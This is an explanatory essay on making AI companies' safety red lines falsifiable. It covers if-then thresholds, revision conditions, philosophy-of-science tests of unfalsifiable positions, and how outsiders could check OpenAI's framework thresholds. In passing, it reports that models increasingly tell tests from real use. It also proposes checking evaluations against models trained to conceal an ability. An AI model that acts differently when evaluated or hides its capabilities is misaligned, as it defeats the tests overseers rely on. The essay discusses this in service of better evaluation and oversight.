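# Making AI Safety Commitments Falsifiable: Triggers, Revision Conditions, Sunset Clauses and External Review

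## What does it mean for a safety commitment to be falsifiable?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies not to do certain things, or to do them only once certain protections are in place. Many are red lines, which are stated limits on building, using or releasing an AI system. The company must not cross these limits, either at all or unless named conditions hold. A claim is falsifiable, in the sense that the philosopher Karl Popper made famous, if some possible observation would show it to be false. Critics of the companies want red lines to have something like this property, so that anyone can point to a breach. The companies also have an interest in testable red lines, because nobody can show that the evidence now favours relaxing a line that can't be tested.

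Frontier AI models are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced existing systems. Developers train a model on a very large body of data rather than building in each ability separately, so they have to find out afterward what it can do. They use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. These evaluations range from a cheap list of biology questions to an expensive laboratory study in which untrained volunteers attempt a difficult procedure with the model's help.

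### Where the commitments came from

In 2023 the nonprofit now called METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that developers tie their plans to such tests. A developer would state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover these limits, the protections, the evaluation procedures, the response (including readiness to pause) and accountability to outsiders. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first such policy in September 2023, and acknowledged that it implied a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. OpenAI and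 Google DeepMind had published their own by mid-2024. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks.

The idea spread at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, according to the UK government. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text ends with a requirement that bears directly on falsifiability: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain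 voluntary.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, described the general form of if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky calls X a "tripwire", though "threshold" is the more common term.

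In Karnofsky's worked example, the threshold is a model's ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In his notes, he roughly defines the person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance as above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. Past the threshold, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or keep it. Because practical tests are easier than the real task,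 the developer can leave a buffer by acting when evaluations suggest that the threshold is near.

This form is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on how large the risk is. People who expect the dangerous capability soon will expect the commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never will expect it to require little beyond the tests. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told sceptics in a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, that if they are right about the danger, the policy will never require an intervention.

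This works only while the tests give clear results, a condition METR attached to its own version of the argument. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In such cases, a sceptic who agreed to pay for tests is also paying for safeguards against a danger nobody has demonstrated, while a worried observer sees a model released before the evidence is settled. An if-then commitment therefore needs a rule for inconclusive tests that both sides accept before they know which of them it will favour.

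### A promise cannot be false

"We will not release a model that can do X" is a promise, and it is odd to call a promise true or false. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard wrote around 1940 that "no one would allow that it could be either true or false", and his student J. L. Austin built a theory of language partly on that observation. Tsohatzidis (2018) recounts in *Performativity and the "True/False Fetish"* that most later philosophers have disagreed with Austin, holding that "I promise to return the book" is a statement that the speaker makes true by uttering it. Tsohatzidis sides with Austin, but the disagreement matters little for red lines. Even on the majority view, the words only make it true that the company has promised, and that remains true if the company breaks its promise a week later.

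The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down what he puts in the cart. The two lists may end up identical, but if the detective's list differs from the cart, the list is wrong, whereas if the shopping list differs from the cart, the shopper made a mistake. A promise is like the shopping list, because if it goes unfulfilled, the fault is in what somebody did.

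The wording of a commitment therefore matters. "We will not release" can be a promise, a forecast or a report of present intentions, and a company that later releases the model can say that it was only describing its plans. The strength of the wording matters too. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies' frameworks change, grades commitments from "must" down to "may", and a company cannot breach a "may" whatever it does.

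Four claims usually accompany a red line, however, and each of them can be false:

- The danger claim: without further safeguards, a model past the threshold would put people at serious risk.
- The measurement claim: this particular model is below the threshold, or above it.
- The compliance claim: the company did what it had promised to do.
- The adequacy claim: the safeguards work.

The danger claim can be tested before any dangerous model exists. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment in which a human expert plays a future AI. One group of novices can message the expert while attempting a set of tasks, and a control group attempts the same tasks without the expert. If both groups did equally well, that would be evidence against the idea that lack of expert advice is what holds novices back, and there would be much less reason for a threshold based on such advice.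 People who warn of catastrophe and people who dismiss the warnings both take positions on claims like this, and both are obliged to name a result that would count against their position.

Part of the case for a threshold cannot be tested by experiment, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and admits that judgements about risk tolerance will always play a large role. A company can at least state the risk tolerance it is using.

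The measurement claim is asymmetric because failing an easy test can rule out a capability, while passing it shows very little. If doing X requires being able to do an easier task T, then a model that really cannot do T cannot do X, but a model that can do T may or may not be able to do X. Karnofsky therefore proposes the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, such as having the model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Karnofsky argues that if a model does well on that test, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability.

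Painter complains that companies' reports blur a related distinction between exploring what a model can do and giving it harder and harder tasks until it begins to fail, then concluding that its ability lies below that point. Only a company that draws this conclusion has made a claim that a later result could contradict. Even then, the model may have failed because of poor prompting or missing tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a failed test weaker evidence than it used to be.

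The compliance claim is the most straightforward of the four because it concerns what a company did and when, though the company holds much of the evidence. It is also the only one that, if false, means the company broke its commitment. A company can keep its commitment even if its threshold doesn't correspond to real danger or its safeguards fail. Critics who treat a failed safeguard as a broken promise confuse effectiveness with compliance, and so does a company that answers doubts about its safeguards by pointing out that it followed its policy.

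*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive from normative claims. Anyone with the test set and scoring rules can check the descriptive claim that a model refuses 94 percent of the harmful requests in that set. The figure supports the normative claim that the model is "adequately mitigated" only alongside a standard for what is adequate. To assess an outside team's report that a model gives no dangerous help above a threshold, a reader needs the test protocol, the threshold with its rationale, and the scope of the test set. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that companies almost never publish the protocol or the rationale.

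### The missing part

As described so far, a commitment has four parts: a threshold, a trigger (the observable result that counts as reaching it), a response, and a justification, which consists of the danger claim and the adequacy claim. If the justification turns out to be wrong, the company should be able to change the commitment. The fifth part is therefore a revision condition: evidence or an event, named in advance, that will lead the company to tighten, relax or withdraw the commitment.

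Two people can solve this problem simply, because the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A company's red line is a promise to the public, which has no way to assemble and release the company, so in practice the company releases itself. The nearest substitute for the public's release is a revision condition, a set of release terms that the company writes before it knows when it will want them.

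Without those terms, a red line can be read either as permanent whatever anyone learns, which hardly anybody believes, or as something the company may move whenever it likes. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they explain themselves in public updates. This requires them only to give a reason afterwards, which a company under commercial pressure can usually find.

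Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that readers could not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes from the companies' own accounts of the revisions. The share falls to 30 percent if vaguely announced changes count as disclosed. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70 percent against 52). A language model did the first round of coding, and no human coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A weakening does not prove bad faith, since the original commitment may have been a mistake. But without a revision condition, readers have no agreed way to tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing out of a commitment.

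METR's 2023 proposal contained one such condition, an early competitor clause. A developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. More than a year later, the Painter talk still listed the question of what would count as advocating for state intervention as open. Nobody had specified how an outsider would recognise that a developer had met the clause's condition.

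### One commitment, rewritten

Take an invented company that publishes this sentence:

> We will not release a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack.

It sounds firm, and the company could hardly be caught breaking it. After any release it can say that the attacks within the model's reach are not serious, or that the model cannot quite carry them out. The first repair is a threshold concrete enough for someone to design a test around:

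> We will not release a model that can, without human help, take control of a computer network like a mid-sized hospital's.

An outsider now knows what the company fears, but the company still decides whether the model "can". It needs a trigger:

> Before each release, an outside laboratory will have the model attack ten unpublished replica networks, using the best tools and tuning the laboratory can devise. If the model takes control of even one network, or if the laboratory cannot finish the test, we will treat the model as having crossed the threshold. A result expires after six months, or sooner if we change the model or its tools.

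One network in ten is a deliberately low bar, which provides the buffer. The clause about unfinished tests supplies the rule for the undecided case. The lapse date is what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a validity period, the time for which a finding counts before someone has to look again. The response comes next, with a definition of "release" so that a limited preview cannot slip past it:

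> "Release" means giving anyone outside the company, apart from the testers, access to the model's answers or its weights. We will not release a model that exceeds the threshold until an outside team has spent 300 hours trying to make it attack the replica networks, has failed, and has published its report.

At this point a breach is easy to describe. The company has broken its word if customers are using the model and there is no current laboratory result, or if the model took a network and there is no published report of a failed attack. Nobody has to settle how dangerous AI is to establish either fact. What the draft still lacks is any statement of why the line is there and what would move it:

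> We draw the line here because we believe such a model would let people without hacking skills shut down hospitals. We will relax the line if a published trial shows that such a model adds less than five percentage points to novices' success rate against replica networks. The trial must compare 400 novices who have the model with 400 who have only ordinary tools, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference must be below five points. We will tighten the line if anyone uses a model that stayed below our trigger to carry out such an attack. We will not relax it in response to a competitor's release. We will announce any other change as a withdrawal of this commitment, sixty days before the change takes effect.

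The numbers are placeholders, but the group size matters. With 100 people in each group instead of 400, and 5 percent of each group succeeding, the confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences compatible with the data) would still reach about six points. Such a trial could find no difference and still fail to meet the condition. With 400 in each group, the interval reaches about three points, so a company that was wrong about the danger would have a realistic chance of showing it.

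If the trial finds a difference of one point, the company can relax the line, and critics who accepted the terms cannot fairly call that a retreat. If instead a rival releases a network-breaking model and the company drops its line the following month, it may have good reasons, but by its own definition it has withdrawn the commitment, and without the notice it promised. Another company might prefer a competitor clause that permits this, naming the kind of rival release that would trigger it and who would confirm that the release had happened. That commitment would be weaker, but outsiders could check it just as well.

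## How have philosophers told principled positions from unfalsifiable ones?

A company that names in advance the trial result that would lead it to relax a red line is doing roughly what Karl Popper asked of scientists. Popper's test was too simple, because people can nearly always explain away an unwelcome result, and sometimes their explanation is right. Later philosophers tried to say when it is reasonable to keep a position after a bad result, and how much a good result supports it.

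### Popper's prohibition

Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his idea to Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler because these seemed to explain everything. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both felt inferior, so one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Both theories could explain every human behaviour Popper could think of, and he came to see this as a weakness.

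Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that stars near the sun's edge should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. People who did not know the theory did not expect this. Popper thought that if the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 had found no shift, they would have refuted Einstein. He concluded that a good scientific theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. A theory that rules nothing out is not scientific by this test, but it can still contain a good deal of truth. Popper did not doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly.

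Defenders of a refuted theory can always rescue it. *Falsifiability*, a chapter of Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, lists four ways to do so. They can add a hypothesis made up for the purpose, change a definition, question the experimenter's competence or honesty, or question the reasoning of the theorist who derived the prediction. A company facing an awkward evaluation could do the equivalent of each. For example, it might say that the testers used unrealistic tools, or that "autonomous" was never meant to cover what the model did.

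Popper accepted adding a new hypothesis to a theory if the theory ruled out more with it than without it. He also allowed people to change their definitions, provided they treated the result as a new theory and tested it again from the start. He objected to changing a word's meaning without saying so.

He also conceded that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form alone whether it is falsifiable, since determined defenders could use the four escapes on any theory. Falsifiability therefore depends partly on whether they have decided beforehand not to use them. A company can publish a decision about its own behaviour more easily than it can settle what AI models will be able to do.

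### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already seen a difficulty for any view like Popper's, which is that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction out of it, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If hypothesis T and assumptions A, B and C together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of the four is false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which.

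The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Duhem's own example. Physicists who thought light was a stream of particles expected it to travel faster in water than in air, and those who thought it was a wave expected the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this showed a mistake somewhere in the whole body of theory behind the particle prediction, but not necessarily in the claim that light is made of particles. He thought physicists could have kept that claim and changed something else if they had wanted to.

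The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none, can give up the belief. They can also conclude that this is not Elm Street, that brick looks different from what they had supposed, or, in desperation, that they are hallucinating. Quine thought some of these responses were more sensible than others. He thought people choose among them by preferring simplicity and small changes to what they already believe. This habit is reasonable, but neither logic nor the observation forces it on them.

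Capability evaluations have the same structure, since poor prompting or missing tools can make a model fail even if it has the ability being tested. When a model fails, a company that wants to release it will prefer to conclude that the model lacks the ability, and the company's critics will prefer to blame the test. When a model passes, the company tends to blame the test and the critics tend to accept the result.

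People should sometimes be allowed to blame an auxiliary assumption when a prediction fails, as an example from astronomy shows. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Rather than abandon the theory, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846, observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

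Mercury's orbit didn't fit the predictions either. Its nearest point to the sun was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier tried the method that had worked for Uranus and proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Nobody ever found it, and the anomaly remained unexplained for decades until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it without an extra planet.

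Le Verrier used the same reasoning to predict Neptune and Vulcan. Popper's rule about additions doesn't separate the two cases, because Le Verrier specified where to look for each planet. The cases differ in that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't.

### Lakatos and the series of revisions

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, accepted that scientists protect their theories and argued that they are often right to. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), a radio talk, he proposed judging a whole research programme, meaning a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. When predictions fail, scientists keep the core and adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it. In Newtonian physics, the laws of motion and gravitation were the hard core, and the assumed number of planets was part of the belt.

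Lakatos judged a programme by what its adjustments achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme must meet two conditions to count as progressive. Each new version must predict something that the earlier versions, and preferably any rivals, did not, and some of those predictions must come true. A programme that meets only the first condition, or neither, is degenerating.

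Neptune met both conditions, while Vulcan met only the first. If astronomers had then claimed that Vulcan was made of transparent matter too thin to see, that revision would have failed the first condition as well, because it would have explained why no one had seen the planet without predicting anything new. Lakatos thought Marxists had made revisions of this kind. Marxism had made bold predictions, for example that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and its defenders explained each failure after it happened. A company's revision of its safety policy can be judged in the same way, by whether it gives outsiders a new way to show that the company has fallen short or only removes an old one.

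However, such a verdict takes time. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Astronomers saw no such shift when Copernicus published in 1543. His followers could reply that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. This was correct, though it sounds like an excuse, and no instrument was good enough to show the shift until 1838. Lakatos admitted that his method offers no "instant rationality". New programmes may need decades of lenient treatment, degenerating ones can recover, and staying with a degenerating programme is not dishonest as long as the record remains public.

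This is acceptable to a historian but much less useful to someone who must decide next month whether a model may go on sale, because anyone a result counts against can ask for more time. Lakatos's insistence on a public record still applies, though, because nobody can judge a series of versions without the earlier ones.

### The invisible gardener

Lakatos worried about defenders who keep adding assumptions, but a position can also lose its content when its holder keeps removing parts of the original claim. The best-known example comes from a debate about religion, *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971). Antony Flew describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One is sure that a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds,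 but the fence never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer now says that the gardener is also intangible, has no scent and does not feel shocks. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

After each test the explorers carry out, the believer qualifies the claim so that the result doesn't count against it. The original claim implied that a patient observer would eventually see the gardener. By the end, the believer uses the same words and may sincerely think nothing has changed, but the claim no longer rules anything out. Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a person who will not let anything count against a statement has stopped asserting it. He therefore asked the other speakers what would have to happen for them to give up their belief. Both sides of the dispute over AI catastrophe have to answer the same question.

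R. M. Hare accepted Flew's argument but said that some convictions are not assertions. He imagined a lunatic who believes that all Oxford dons want to murder him, and who takes every kindness from a don as proof of cunning. Nothing can count against the belief, yet it matters that he has it and other people don't. Hare called such a background attitude a "blik" and thought that sane people have them too, for instance about whether a car's steering will hold.

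Basil Mitchell's reply is more useful to people defending a position under pressure. In his story, a partisan in an occupied country spends a night talking to a stranger, who says that he secretly commands the resistance and asks to be trusted whatever happens. The partisan is convinced. Afterwards he sometimes sees the stranger helping the resistance and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing patriots over, but he goes on believing. Unlike Hare's lunatic, he had an initial reason for his trust, and he admits that the arrests count against it, though not decisively.

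Mitchell was right that the partisan can reasonably keep trusting the Stranger despite evidence against him, and most sensible people treat their considered views the same way. But he also asked how long the partisan could keep this up before it became silly, and answered that nobody can say in advance. That is awkward for a public commitment, because the public has no personal meeting to base its trust on and needs a way to tell reasonable trust from delusion before the harm accumulates. Even if no single observation will be decisive, the holder of a position can at least say beforehand which observations will count, and by how much.

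### How hard was the test?

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo takes up the "severity" of a test, a term Popper used without properly defining it. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (Mayo, 2018), she argues that data that agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement whether or not the claim was true. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025), she writes that a claim passes a severe test when the test would probably have found evidence of a flaw if the claim had one.

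Her first example is a scandal at Duke University. Between 2007 and 2010, over a hundred patients signed up for trials in which a prediction model was supposed to tailor their cancer treatment. Researchers normally check such a model on samples they held back while building it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. When two statisticians at another cancer centre kept the samples for building and checking the model separate, it predicted no better than chance. The developer Anil Potti dismissed their result because they had not followed his method, but that method could hardly have revealed that the model was bad.

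Mayo also gives an everyday example of a good test. Before leaving for Britain, she weighs herself on three different scales and checks that each registers an extra three pounds when she holds three one-pound books. When she returns, all three scales show that she has gained four pounds or more, and they still register three pounds for the books. One scale could be faulty, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three weighed the books correctly and her incorrectly, so her conclusion that she gained weight is more reliable than any single reading.

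The books matter because they show what the scales do with a known weight. Testers could similarly check a capability evaluation by running it on a model that certainly has the ability, perhaps because they trained it to have and conceal the ability, and seeing whether the evaluation detects it. Without a check like this, a company that reports a clean result is asking readers to trust an evaluation that nobody has calibrated. For the most dangerous capabilities, there may be no model that certainly has them, and testers then have to calibrate on something easier and argue that the result carries over. This limits how severe the test can be, especially for the thresholds that people care about most.

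The severity of a test also affects how reasonable the earlier rescues are. A critic can fairly doubt an evaluation's result when nobody knows how often the evaluation catches anything. But if it has caught planted abilities nineteen times out of twenty, a critic who says the testers missed something this time must give evidence for that claim.

### Keeping the accounts balanced

Probability theory offers a way to say how much a result should count. Let H be a hypothesis, E a piece of evidence, P(H) the probability that someone gives to H beforehand, and P(H|E) the probability they would give it after learning E. Then

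P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E).

A person's belief today has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name, and mathematicians call it the law of total expectation.

Suppose somebody gives a 30 percent probability to the hypothesis that a new model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. They think there is a 20 percent chance that next month's evaluation will show it doing so, and say that this would raise their belief to 70 percent. They have now also committed themselves to a number for a clean result, whether or not they meant to:

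0.30 = (0.70 × 0.20) + (P(H|not E) × 0.80)

The first product is 0.14, which leaves 0.16 for the second, so P(H|not E) is 0.16 divided by 0.80, or 0.20. A clean result therefore has to lower their credence in H from 30 percent to 20 percent, while a positive result would raise it to 70 percent. Weighted by probability, the 40-point rise and the 10-point fall are equal, since 40 × 0.20 and 10 × 0.80 are both 8. Someone who says that a positive result would alarm them but a clean one would mean nothing has made an arithmetical mistake, and so has a sceptic who would be reassured by a clean result but would dismiss a positive one.

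Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the error with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a bad life as a sign of guilt, but they took a good life as one too, because witches take care to seem virtuous. They also saw guilt in the accused whether she was afraid or calm in prison. Anyone watching a single trial would hear only half of each argument and might find it plausible. This is a good reason to make people write down both halves before they know the result.

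The worked example also shows why severity matters. If the model has the ability, the evaluation will show it only about 47 percent of the time (0.14 divided by 0.30). Because the test misses more than half of all dangerous models, a clean result deserves little weight and lowers the probability that the model has the ability only from 30 percent to 20. If the same test caught 95 percent of dangerous models, with no more false alarms than before, a clean result would lower it to about 2 percent. Finding no evidence of risk is therefore some evidence of no risk, contrary to the old slogan, provided that somebody looked and had some chance of finding the risk. If they hardly looked, that evidence is so weak that the slogan is nearly true.

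People with very different initial beliefs can use the same test. Suppose a sceptic gives the hypothesis only a 3 percent chance but agrees about how often the original evaluation catches dangerous models and how often it raises a false alarm. A positive result should raise the sceptic's estimate to about 14 percent, and a clean one should lower it to just under 2 percent. The two people still disagree afterwards, but their estimates have moved in the same direction, and neither can claim that both possible results would support their view. A commitment is therefore easier to write around a test result than around anyone's level of belief.

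The identity only makes a person's probabilities consistent with one another, and somebody can satisfy it by declaring the evaluation irrelevant, so that neither outcome changes their view. Hare's lunatic could do that. He would have to stop citing friendly dons as proof of cunning, but he could still refuse to count their friendliness as evidence against his belief. Mayo has a deeper objection to this approach, which is that a claim can be probable without having been well tested. Long before 2012, physicists thought that the Higgs particle probably existed, but nobody had tested the claim well until about then. Likewise, the Duke researchers' confidence in their model did not make up for poor testing. A reader who learns that a company considers a risk to be below 1 percent still doesn't know whether anyone has tried hard to find the risk. A revision condition should therefore name a test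 and how good the test has to be, rather than a degree of confidence.

### Lines that rest on values

All of these tests are for claims about how the world is, but some red lines depend on such claims very little or not at all. For example, a company might refuse to build a system that identifies political dissidents for the police. No trial would lead the company to reconsider, because it objects to the system working exactly as intended. The refusal is a moral judgment rather than a forecast, so it would be a mistake to call it unscientific because no observation could refute it.

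A moral constraint rules out conduct rather than events, so a company can still be held to one if other people can tell when the company has broken it. They can also check whether the company keeps to the constraint when doing so is against its interests, and whether it judges friends and rivals alike.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each member state promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. No clause allows the ban to lapse if such weapons turn out to be less terrible than people thought. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in *Callinicus* (1925) that gas was more humane than shells, because far fewer of the people it injured died. He may have been right about the proportions, but a government that regards poisoning people as an abhorrent way to fight can accept his figures and keep the ban.

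Compliance, by contrast, is a matter of fact. Members declare their stocks and chemical plants, international inspectors visit them, and any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another, though governments have been reluctant to use that power. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria still used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but investigators established this and the other members suspended its voting rights. Inspectors do have to exercise some judgement, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and whether a given stock is a weapon depends partly on its purpose and quantity.

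Another argument for lines of this kind does not depend on morality. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies in war who cannot negotiate the details need a limit that each can expect the other to recognise. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Schelling granted that a more complicated rule might make better sense on its merits, but both sides can arrive at the simple one without talking, and neither can cross it a little way and claim to have stayed inside.

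Most AI red lines rest partly on values and partly on evidence, and the people who hold them often haven't said how much they rely on each. One way to find out is to ask whether they would keep the line if the danger turned out not to exist. If they would, the line rests on a value; if not, it rests on evidence. They owe the public a clear account of what counts as a breach in both cases, but a line that rests on evidence also needs a revision condition. They have to answer early, because a campaigner who calls for a ban on the grounds that a technology is dangerous, and says only after the danger has failed to appear that it was always a question of principle, has done what Flew's believer did. A company does the same if it defends a release on the evidence and then appeals to a principle of open access when the evidence turns against it. Either may hold the new position honestly, but must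 defend it separately.

It seems right for a red line to have no revision condition when it rests on a value that the holder would not give up in response to better information. Omitting the condition may also be justified for a red line about danger, if the only conclusive test would be to let the harm happen or if the people judging exceptions stand to gain from them. A company in a race will find the argument for an exception most convincing when its judgement is worst, so a crude rule may work better than a subtle one, much as Schelling preferred "no gas". The argument from danger is weaker than the argument from values because it assumes that making a bad exception would be much worse than refusing a good one, which is an empirical claim that might be wrong.

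An unconditional line will sometimes block something harmless or valuable, and its holder cannot correct the mistake without breaking a promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention eases this problem by letting a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The member leaves publicly, and the rule stays the same for everyone else. Without such an exit, a company that has promised never to build a certain kind of system, and now badly wants to, will be tempted to define what it is building as something else. Anyone who writes an unconditional line should therefore define its terms more carefully than they would for a line with a revision condition, and should have someone outside the company decide the doubtful cases.

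## How do AI companies' red lines work, and how much can an outsider check?

The red lines in the companies' frontier safety frameworks depend mostly on evidence rather than on values, so outsiders need to know which evidence counts and who evaluates it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are structured differently, but each contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The companies worry that once models do much of the work of improving models, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them.

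### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in three areas that it thinks could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

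At every Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the bluntest instruction in the three frameworks. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, so it can end the halt without any outsider agreeing that the standard is good enough. It must also have adequate safeguards working during development, and it judges those too. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way by August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity.

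To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the line. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, which can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI does not publish the indicative thresholds in the framework. Even an outsider who knew them and the model's scores could not tell from those alone what OpenAI should have concluded, because the decision also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

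A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. An independent laboratory with access to the model could settle much of this, because it could test whether the exploits work. It would still have to decide how many systems count as "many", and whether "all severity levels" means one flaw of each grade or something more demanding. "Novel" is harder to check, because someone would have to compare the attack with every earlier one, including those that governments keep secret.

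### A fifth of the time

OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement as fully automated AI research and development, and names two signs of it, either of which is enough. The one with numbers is that the model causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024.

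Outsiders cannot work out that baseline from release dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025. The step from o1 to o3 took 14 weeks counting to the announcement or 31 counting to the release, so a fifth of that time is about three weeks or about six. OpenAI's staff know when each model existed inside the company, but they would still need a way to show that a later pair of models is as far apart as o1 and o3. The framework contains no measure for this.

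Showing that the model caused the improvement is even harder. A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people, so somebody has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without the model. That estimate requires OpenAI's records of staffing, computing and who or what ran which experiments, which the public does not have.

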